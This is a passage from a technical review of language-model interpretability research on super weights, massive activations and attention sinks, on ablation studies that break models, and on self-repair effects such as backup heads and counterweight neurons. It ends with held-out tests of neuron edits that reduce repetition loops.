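5. Each head computes a key from this vector, which it compares with the queries from later tokens. The key is nearly constant too. In some heads, the queries match it better than they match the other keys, so most of the attention goes to the first token.

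A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. Attending to the first token lets the head give the others little weight. Sun and colleagues think this helps some heads concentrate on nearby text.

Periods and line breaks can also produce massive activations. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found one in Mistral-7B at the first period instead of the first word. It moved to the beginning-of-sequence token when they put that token at the start.

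#### Where massive activations arise

Sun and colleagues traced massive activations to one or two early blocks per model. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the activations emerge in the same layers as the super weights, layer 1 and layer 3 respectively. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that they emerge in a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7, where the scale of the RMSNorm before the MLP block enlarges the first token's vector and the MLP weights then amplify it much more. However, OLMo-7B has super weights in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24, so a single layer may not explain every model.

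*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) describes the sudden growth in terms of a layer's leading singular direction, the direction that a matrix approximating the layer stretches most. The first token and later tokens develop very long vectors in different ways.

The link to attention sinks is less settled. Yu and colleagues expected the sinks to disappear when they removed the super weight, but the sinks persisted, possibly because a quarter of the massive activation remained. Suppose the first token's vector has one entry of 1,000, and its other entries together have a length of 100. After normalisation, the large entry accounts for 99.5% of the vector's length. If it shrank to 250, it would still account for 93%. Llama-7B broke even though the sinks survived, so losing them cannot fully explain the failure.

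### Removing five neurons

Oh and colleagues removed whole neurons instead of single weights. They gave the model a beginning-of-sequence token, found the layer where the massive activation starts, and picked the five neurons with the largest activations there. They then set these neurons' gate and up weights to zero, which is the same as zero-ablating the neurons at every position. In a second test, they kept those five and zeroed all the other neurons in the layer.

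| Model | Intact: perplexity, accuracy | Five neurons removed | Only those five kept in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75, 73.0% | 104.57, 39.4% | 10.15, 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68, 80.1% | 11,136, 38.9% | 3.47, 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41, 81.3% | 1,786, 38.1% | 2.47, 76.4% |

Perplexity is on WikiText, and accuracy is the average over five tasks.

Removing five neurons did more damage than removing the thousands of others in the same layer. Oh and colleagues conclude that pretraining concentrates on the weights of these few neurons. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the experiment, is that the massive activation starts only in this layer, while the rest of the layer's output resembles what many other layers contribute.

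The effect is weaker in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks. When Oh and colleagues zeroed 50 neurons in the Mixtral expert that handles the beginning-of-sequence token, performance fell considerably, but the model did not break down completely.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in mixture-of-experts models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single weights that were as important in four of these models. All four had activation spikes, but zeroing the candidate weights made only Qwen3-MoE incoherent. Its three critical weights were in experts that the earlier paper had identified. Zeroing them also reduced attention to the first token, which did not happen in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Wesel suspects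 that Qwen3-MoE differs because its training balanced the load between experts over larger batches, but has not tested this.

Wesel also found that some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts, so candidates from a single forward pass still need to be tested by ablation. The threshold for a spike is also a matter of judgement. *Float8@2bits* (2026), which uses the search for model compression, sets it by hand to 50 for the first-generation Llama models (7B to 30B) and Llama 3.1 8B, and to 200 for Qwen3. For all other models, it sets the threshold to infinity and so exempts no weights.

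### A search based on perplexity

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of "critical neurons" whose removal destroys a model's language ability. They first add random noise to the token vectors of a 30-token text, 100 times, and score each neuron by

importance = average of |activation on the clean text − activation on the noisy text|

They then zero the neurons in order of importance, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

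Their "neurons" are apparently entries in the output of any weight matrix. Most of the critical ones are in the output of a down projection, the vector that the whole MLP block adds to the residual stream. Zeroing one of these entries removes every neuron's contribution to it, so the counts are not comparable with those of Oh and colleagues.

Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 3 and 45 entries were enough:

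| Model | Entries set to zero | Perplexity on WikiText-103 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

The rise of 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, although the abstract mentions it in the same sentence as a 72B model. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the damage only just passed the tenfold threshold, and zeroing up to 1,000 entries did not produce a hundredfold rise.

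A perplexity of 1.6 million is worse than giving equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, which would produce a perplexity of 128,256. The damaged model must be giving the correct tokens much less than an equal share of the probability. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, answered every sample question with a string of backslashes after the damage.

A search that removes one entry at a time would miss the four in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Perplexity on one sample was 17.9 before any removal. Removing a single entry never raised it above 18.5, and removing three never raised it above 24.9, but removing all four raised it to 1.59 million. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a tightly coupled circuit that fails only as a whole. The result could also mean that any one of the entries is enough to keep the first token's vector nearly constant after normalisation.

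The search found the same number of critical entries in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for each of 16 texts in five languages. Removing entries identified in one version of a model also broke its base and fine-tuned relatives. These results are expected if the entries carry a signal that barely depends on the text.

### Models trained without massive activations

A trained model may depend on massive activations even if it could have learned to do without them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style 7B models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, and changing one part of the design or training at a time. They used a "sink ratio" to measure how common attention sinks were.

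| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Ordinary GeLU MLP instead of a gated one | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each attention head, controlled by the current residual stream | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
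| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Massive activations and attention sinks do not require each other. DynamicTanh squashes each entry of the vector separately, so one huge entry cannot shrink the others. With it, massive activations nearly disappeared but attention sinks became more common. Training only on later positions made sinks rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold.

An extra RMSNorm limits how much a block can add to the residual stream, which explains the smaller spikes. Gemma 2 also normalises the output of its MLP blocks, so results on Llama may not carry over to it.

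Several of these models had much smaller activations but predicted text as well as the standard one. So massive activations are not necessary for good language modelling, even though removing them from a trained model can break it.

### What the damage shows

Removing a neuron or weight may break a model because the model loses information about the text, or because it loses a nearly constant signal that later layers were trained to expect. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If every text begins with the same beginning-of-sequence token, each activation at that position therefore has the same value in every text. It cannot carry information about what follows, even if removing it badly damages the model.

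Experiments also suggest that some broken models keep much of their knowledge. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the smaller OLMo-1B, however, accuracy fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing.

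A damaged model's score depends on how the benchmark obtains answers. Wesel compared the logits of the four answer letters and found that Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance, although it could no longer write a coherent sentence. Qin and colleagues asked the models to write out their answers in a fixed format, and three damaged models of 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Random guessing would score higher on the multiple-choice ones. The zeros show that the models could not produce usable answers, but they don't show that the models had lost the underlying knowledge.

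#### Zero ablation and the mean

Yu's, Oh's and Qin's teams all set weights or activations to zero. Mean ablation would preserve a neuron's constant contribution, but only if the mean is taken over the right positions. If a neuron is active only at the first token, its average over all positions is a tiny fraction of its activation there. Using that average would do nearly as much damage as zero ablation, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the neuron carries information about the text.

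Mean ablation here should use the average over first tokens alone. If all texts start with the same token, replacing the activation with this average cannot change anything, so the test is uninformative. The test is more useful for a model like Qwen3-4B, which has no beginning-of-sequence token, so its first token differs between texts. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector in this model was nearly the same for different inputs once the massive activation had formed. If the model depends on this constant signal, replacing the activations responsible for it with their first-token mean should do little harm.

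#### Tests that separate the two explanations

The following tests would help to identify what a critical neuron contributes:

1. Zero the neuron at the first position only, then at every position except the first. If nearly all the damage comes from the first position, the model depends on the constant signal there.
2. If the first token varies, replace the neuron's activation there with its value from another text. Little damage would mean that the differences between texts hardly matter.
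3. Zero the neuron everywhere, but put back the massive activation using a fixed value from other texts. This tests whether a constant alone can repair the model.
4. Zero the neuron while holding the attention weights of later heads at their original values. If this prevents the damage, the neuron acts mainly by controlling where those heads attend.

If periods or line breaks also carry massive activations, the first three tests should treat those positions like the first token.

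Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment is close to the second half of the first test, since it leaves the super weight at zero for the other tokens. The model remained badly damaged, which suggests that the super weight does something important beyond the first token, unless massive activations at later tokens account for the remaining damage. The constant signal therefore explains at most part of the damage in Llama-7B.

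Scaling an activation is less informative than these tests. When Qin and colleagues halved the seven critical entries in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, perplexity rose only from 5.54 to 6.09. Scaling them to 30% of their normal size raised it to 2,194, and zeroing them raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8. These results are compatible with both explanations, because a halved or reversed activation still contains whatever information the original did, and it still provides a large constant if the original was constant.

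### Training super weights alone

Subramanian and colleagues found in July 2026 that these few important weights are poor targets for fine-tuning. They trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy and kept all others fixed. Accuracy fell from 60.7% in the smaller model and 73.3% in the larger one to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training the neighbouring weights in each matrix as well, for up to 36,864 in total, did not help.

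As a control, they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections of OLMo-1B, excluding the super weights. Accuracy rose to 64.2%. The control used only one random seed, so the small gain over the original model may be due to chance, but the gap between 64% and 26% is much harder to attribute to chance.

It is less clear which weights caused the failure. The methods section describes selecting weights by size, but the limitations section says the training used the super weights that Yu and colleagues found from activation spikes. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 8,192 weights must have been selected another way. The experiment is better evidence about training a model's largest weights in isolation than about super weights.

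All the runs also used the same learning rate. Training changed the selected weights by 8% on average, and some by as much as 31%. If later layers depend on a stable signal from these weights, changes of this size could disrupt every prediction. A lower learning rate might have done less harm.

### Would weight norm have found them?

Weight size alone does not reliably identify these weights. Llama-7B's super weight is not the model's largest weight, and Yu and colleagues removed 7,000 other weights, including larger ones, with little effect. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five newer models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B-it, and found no measurable effect. They did not look for activation spikes in those models, so the models may still have super weights. Qin and colleagues did break the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B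 by zeroing four entries.

The norm of an output vector can hide a single extreme weight. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 output weights of 0.02, which gives it a norm of 1.28. Raising one of them to 0.8 makes that weight 40 times as large as the others, but the norm rises only to 1.51. The neuron would stand out more if it were measured by its largest weight or by the kurtosis of its weights.

Ranking neurons by weight norm can still help find relevant candidates. In GPT-2 Medium, most of the neurons with the largest norms responded to the beginning-of-sequence token, but this does not show that removing them would break the model.

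A score that combines all three weight vectors of a gated neuron is more promising. For neuron i and entry k of the residual stream, it is

|w_out,i,k| × ‖w_gate,i‖ × ‖w_in,i‖

Sun and colleagues computed a related quantity for Llama 2 7B by summing the corresponding matrices for all neurons in a block and taking the norm of the sum. This norm was exceptionally large only for the residual stream entries that carry massive activations, and only in the blocks that create or cancel them. The weights alone would have been enough to find where massive activations start in that model, but the output norm leaves out two of the three factors.

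## When other parts of the model offset an ablation

A neuron can matter a great deal to a prediction and still have a small ablation effect, because later parts of the model may change their output in ways that compensate for its removal. Researchers call this self-repair. The best-known case involves attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Three "name mover" heads write the correct name to the residual stream on the Mary-and-John prompts, where the model has to name the person who receives something. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that the model still favoured that name after they ablated these heads, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, replaced most of the missing contribution.

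*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup heads offset the removal of name movers. In the intact model, the correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's, and removing the three name movers changes that margin by only 0.28. Removing the eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. A search that ablates one component at a time would therefore underrate the name movers, because the backups compensate for their removal, and the backups, because they do little while the name movers are present.

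The same may be true of the four entries in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that Qin and colleagues had to zero together to break the model.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for backup behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt they removed one whole attention layer at a time by resample ablation. They then compared every later layer's direct effect (DE) on the logit of the model's top token before and after the ablation. By "direct effect" they mean the frozen-norm effect. The total compensation is

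compensatory effect = Σ (DE after − DE before) over later attention layers + Σ (DE after − DE before) over later MLP blocks

Suppose the removed layer had added 2.0 to the top token's logit. After the ablation, a later attention layer raises its contribution from 0.5 to 1.3, and a late MLP block that had been lowering the logit by 1.0 now lowers it by only 0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0.

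Both kinds of change occurred in Chinchilla. McGrath and colleagues named the increase in a later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect. The late MLP blocks usually lowered the top token's logit, and lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was missing. For middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP blocks' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

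Wang's team suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would have a similar effect to dropout, but they did not test this.

They also described two simple circuits that give the same result under ablation. In both, the output is x + f, where x is one component's contribution and f is a later component's response. In the first, f is always −x, so the output is zero whether or not x is present. In the second, f is normally zero but supplies the usual value of x whenever x is missing. Removing x has no effect on the output of either circuit, even though the second normally uses x.

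### A head that adds 0.5 and costs 0.2

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and tested them on ordinary text. Their models included GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where both changes are for the correct next token, and DE is again the frozen-norm effect. Take a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text brings its direct effect close to zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Logit attribution would put the head's effect at 0.5 and ablation would put it at 0.2. Both numbers are correct, but the 0.5 is what the head wrote, and the 0.2 is what the model lost without it.

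Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better with the head ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and studied two mechanisms that contribute to it.

One is the final normalisation. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

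Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes S′ smaller than S and enlarges every remaining contribution. If the correct token's logit was 10, an S′ about 3% smaller than S is enough to produce the whole 0.3 of self-repair in the example, even if no later head or neuron changes its output. The logit becomes 1.032 × (10 − 0.5) ≈ 9.8, so it falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

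How often the divisor shrinks depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, we can take the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that, across models, normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The raw ratios were too extreme to use, so they limited the percentage on each token to between 0 and 100 before averaging. With this limit, they point out, 30% could also mean that normalisation outweighs the head's entire effect in 30% of cases.

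The other mechanism involves small sets of neurons in the final MLP block. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the block, restored 10% of the head's direct effect by itself in more than 40% of cases. Many of the strongest repairing neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure. They suggest a link with suppression neurons.

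The neurons that offset the ablation varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons in the block also changed slightly, in both directions, so a list of the top few makes the repair look more concentrated than it was.

### Verdict neurons in four models

In October, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) proposed a single explanation for much of this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that seem to compensate already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases this opposition.

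They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The capital of Norway is Oslo" and "The capital of Norway is Bergen". For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of words for the correct answer minus the average logit of words for the wrong one, just after "Answer:".

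In each model, one or two MLP neurons turned out to carry much of the verdict. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the values they take on the partner statement, and recorded the margin summed over both members of the pair:

| Model | Verdict neurons | Margin, intact | Margin after the swap | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18.11065 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
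| Gemma-2-9B-it | 28.2046 and 33.4294 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.13149 and 24.14758 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 20.14286 and 19.8228 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the neurons carrying more than half of the total effect. But the swap reverses the neurons' signal, which is a bigger change than removing it. If the margin responds roughly linearly, removing the signal would shrink it by about half as much, or around a quarter, which is still a lot for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands.

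### Replacement values as doses

To compare a swap with an ordinary ablation, Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value on one scale. For a prompt x and its partner x′, let a(x) and a(x′) be the verdict neuron's normal activations, and

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Replacing the activation on prompt x with a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is +1 when the activation is unchanged, 0 when it is midway between the two statements' activations, and −1 when it equals the partner statement's activation.

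Suppose a neuron activates at 3 on a true statement and at 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, and Δ is −2 for the true prompt and +2 for the false one. The last two replacement values in the table are invented.

| Replacement | New value | Dose on the true prompt | Dose on the false prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap with the partner | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
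| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation, if the reference mean is 2.4 | 2.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Resample ablation from another true statement | 3.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |

Zero ablation changes the signal differently on each prompt and removes it on neither. On the true prompt, it moves the activation from 3 past 1 to 0, so the neuron indicates "false" more strongly than it would on a false statement. On the false prompt, it moves the activation from 1 to 0, farther from the value for a true statement, which strengthens the correct signal. The average dose over the pair is 0, so the averaged result can look like a clean removal.

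The dose also grows as the contrast between the two activations shrinks. If the activations were 2.1 and 1.9, zero ablation would give doses of −20 and +20. Mean ablation is safer because the mean usually lies close to the midpoint when the reference texts are balanced, but it still produced doses as large as 5.1 in these models. In GPT-2 Small, mean-ablating the name mover head 9.6 gave doses outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

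### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the model respond to the dose. They chose candidates from the weights alone, looking for output directions that strongly promote or suppress words about truth or falsity. They found 81 such directions after the verdict neurons. Of these, 54 were MLP neurons, and almost all the others were directions inside attention heads.

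At each dose, they replaced a candidate's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the verdict neurons had received the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This is the candidate's contribution E, which is positive if it supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. They fitted

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part that does not depend on the verdict neurons, and γ measures how strongly the candidate follows them. The researchers call a candidate with a negative γ a counterweight, because it opposes the verdict neurons' signal, and one with a positive γ a relay, because it passes the signal on.

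Neuron 31.8773 in Mistral is a counterweight, with own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, where λ is 1, −0.39 at the midpoint, and about +0.01 after a full swap. The measured contributions were close, at about −0.76 in the intact model and +0.04 after the swap. On this account, the contribution rises by 0.40 between the intact model and the midpoint because the neuron still opposes a signal in proportion to its strength, and the signal is weaker at the midpoint. A researcher who compared only those two conditions might instead conclude that the neuron's behaviour had changed to compensate.

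For 68 of the 81 directions, γ was reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, six narrowly missed the threshold and seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical of the models as a whole, because the sample included only directions with recognisable truth or falsity words.

The researchers fitted the lines to results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the test results, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted those results better, so the response is smooth and nearly, but not exactly, linear. It flattens past −1, where only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines.

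The weights partly predict which components will respond. Ahmad and colleagues computed the cosine between a verdict neuron's output weights and the weights with which a later direction reads the residual stream, then compared it with the cosines for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. This score had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ. It does not predict γ's sign, so it does not distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlated about as well with a direction's effect in the intact model, so it may not be specific to γ.

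### Response to damage or standing opposition?

If backup components respond only to damage, their contributions should stay flat until the signal falls below some level, and then rise. If they oppose the signal all the time, every small change in the signal should change their contributions. Earlier ablation studies could not distinguish these possibilities. At layer 23 of Chinchilla, for example, the direct effect of the removed attention layer explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. Either a component that always subtracts 70% of what the layer writes or a backup component that supplies 70% of whatever is missing would produce this pattern.

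The half doses are more informative because they weaken the signal within a single prompt without removing it. The contributions changed gradually, which favours standing opposition. The counterweights checked in the base versions of the four models responded the same way, so post-training did not create them.

The result also holds in the case where self-repair was first found. In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of two name movers and measured the ten later-layer heads in the published circuit. Seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the backup name movers. The strongest by far was head 10.7, which earlier work had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict.

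This can be reconciled with Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant, because a component's contribution in the intact model is own + γ, which can be zero even when γ is not. For example, a head with own = 0.13 and γ = −0.13 contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 0.13 at λ = 0. It would look dormant in any test that left the name movers intact.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with both accounts. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name in the Mary-and-John task and split the repair into three parts. With ten heads removed, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less. All other heads and MLP blocks together contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the remaining 0.14 or so. The 0.32 reflects existing suppression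 that the ablation reduced. The 0.51 could be of either kind, because it is a net change over many components, each of which may respond gradually or switch on.

Their comparison across model sizes also fits standing opposition. They removed enough heads in each Pythia model to cut 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Pythia-410M recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original margin, while Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38 logits. The suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so ablation could release much less opposition in the large model. The large model's backup heads still helped: in a separate test with somewhat heavier damage, holding those heads at their normal output raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Repair measured in a small model is therefore a poor predictor of repair in a larger one, at least on this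 task.

Standing opposition probably explains a good part of what looks like repair in these experiments. How much it explains elsewhere is unclear, because the results on verdict neurons come from one task and one answer position, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component with no slope in the intact model could still switch on after an ablation, and a search for words about truth might miss it.

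They also suggest that much of the noise in earlier studies comes from uncontrolled doses. This is plausible for tasks with matched prompts. However, Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, where a token has no counterpart in a matched prompt from which to define m and Δ, so the explanation is untested there.

### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the normalisation divisor could explain the changes they saw. They followed one counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, over 50 pairs per model. In half of the comparisons, the divisor would have moved the counterweight's contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. In the rest, it explained at most 4.5% of the change, and no more than 0.6% at a dose of −1. All three counterweights switched from opposition to support, which a change of divisor could not have caused because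 it only multiplies a contribution by a positive number.

This does not refute the earlier estimate of 30%, because the studies measured different things:

| | Rushing and Nanda | Gupta and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | One head's output replaced with its output on other text | Ten heads set to zero | One or two neurons moved to or past their value on the partner prompt |
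| Measured on | Logit of the correct token | Difference between two names' logits | One later neuron's contribution to the verdict margin |
| Part due to normalisation | About 30% of the head's direct effect | About 14% of the repair | At most 4.5% of the change in contribution |

The change in the residual stream's length depends mostly on the type of intervention. Deleting a head usually shortens the stream. Swapping a neuron's activation replaces one vector with another, so the length may hardly change, and it often grew when the new activation was extreme. Ahmad and colleagues recommend holding the normalization divisor fixed as a control whenever an experiment deletes something.

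The choice of output matters too, because a change of divisor usually affects a single logit more than a difference between two logits.

None of the three percentages applies to deleting a single neuron on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is small for most neurons other than entropy neurons.

### Testing for hidden importance

A neuron with a large frozen-norm effect and a small total effect is worth testing further. Ablating it again with the normalisation divisor held fixed shows whether the divisor explains the difference. If it does not, one can hold later heads and MLP blocks at their intact activations, a few at a time, as Gupta and colleagues did with the backup heads. If the loss is higher when a component cannot adjust, that component was offsetting the ablation.

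Joint ablation tests whether two neurons compensate for each other. If removing neuron A lowers the output by 0.1 logits, removing B lowers it by 0.1 and removing both lowers it by 0.8, neither neuron is unimportant. The comparison needs controls, because removing more of a model also moves it further from its normal state. Gong and colleagues searched for other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Removing those sets did not expose the backup heads, so the backups were specific to the name movers and not a general reaction to damage.

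Testing all pairs of neurons would take far too many runs. Gong and colleagues instead remove the known component first, then rank the others by how much their ablation effects grow. For the eight backup heads, this method had a 94% chance of ranking a backup above a head that wasn't one, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Ranking every neuron in GPT-2 Medium this way would need nearly 200,000 runs per prompt. A gradient-based version did almost as well on the heads and would need only a few passes. Gong and colleagues tested both versions only on attention heads, so the versions' accuracy on neurons is unknown.

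If two neurons carry the same signal, an experiment should change both. In Gemma, swapping both verdict neurons raised the average contribution of 12 opposing directions by 0.43, compared with 0.34 and 0.13 for swapping each one alone.

For tasks with matched prompts, graded interventions give more information than a single deletion. The experimenter computes m and Δ for each pair, sets the neuron to doses of +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1, and plots the contribution of each suspected compensator. A steady slope indicates standing opposition or a relay, and a flat stretch followed by a jump would indicate a component that switches on. Pairs with a very small Δ are best excluded because the neuron barely distinguishes their prompts. The same formula gives the dose that a zero or mean ablation applied in an earlier experiment. If many of those doses fall outside the range from −1 to +1, the experimenter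 should repeat the experiment at the midpoint before concluding that the neuron does or does not matter.

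## Testing a located neuron on new prompts, seeds and models

A neuron that matters on the prompts used to find it may have little effect on others. A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons will also turn up some that score well by chance. In their study of repetition loops in the Gemma 4 models, Lazaridis and colleagues checked for both problems by testing their edits on new prompts and seeds and comparing them with edits to randomly chosen neurons. Some, but not all, of the edits passed these tests.

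### Finding the neurons behind a repetition loop

When asked for the 88 constellations, the E2B model got most of the first 47 entries right, then answered "Volans" for the remaining 41. Other outputs repeated one short phrase until they reached the limit of 1,536 tokens. A simple program flagged both kinds of loop. On 81 outputs that people also judged, it caught 82% of the repetitive ones, and 88% of the outputs it flagged were repetitive.

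For the search, the researchers ran eight list prompts with eight seeds each, with the model's thinking mode on and off, for a total of 128 outputs per model. They then took one looping output, zeroed the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn, and measured how much the probability of the next token in the loop changed. Within a candidate layer, they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of zeroing each neuron. Finally, they edited the output weights of the top neurons and regenerated complete answers.

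In E2B, the best layer to edit differed from the layer with the strongest signal. The captured loop repeated the constellation Scorpius, and the model gave its first token, "Scor", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing layer 13's MLP block cut this to 0.017, and zeroing layer 15's cut it to 0.002. But when the researchers removed neurons in layer 15, the model switched to a different constellation. They tried edits in layers 8 to 20, and only those in layer 10 reliably stopped the loops without hurting benchmark scores.

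Zeroing the most important neuron there, 10.3513, changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001 at the tested position. Lazaridis and colleagues think the neuron has a small effect at every token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens. The test also started from an output that was already looping, so it was better suited to finding what keeps a loop going than what starts one.

Zeroing the top three neurons in layer 10 reduced the loops from 13 of 128 to 4. Reversing the sign of neuron 10.3513's output weights eliminated all 13.

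### Results on held-out prompts and seeds

The researchers finalized their edits before testing them on eight new seeds and six new prompts. Four prompts were rewordings of ones from the search, and the other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 search outputs | Loops in 96 held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 10.3513 reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
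| E2B | 10.3513 reversed at 80% strength, 12.3838 tripled | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B-A4B | 3 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

With the final edits (the two-neuron version in E2B), loops fell from 51 to 6 of 512 on the search data, an 88% reduction, and from 46 to 12 of 384 on the held-out data, a 74% reduction.

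The single-neuron edit lost most of its apparent benefit on held-out data. It stopped five of the six loops but caused three new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81 of 96. One reason may be that 12 of the 13 loops in the search data came from the constellations prompt, so the researchers had in effect chosen this neuron using one prompt.

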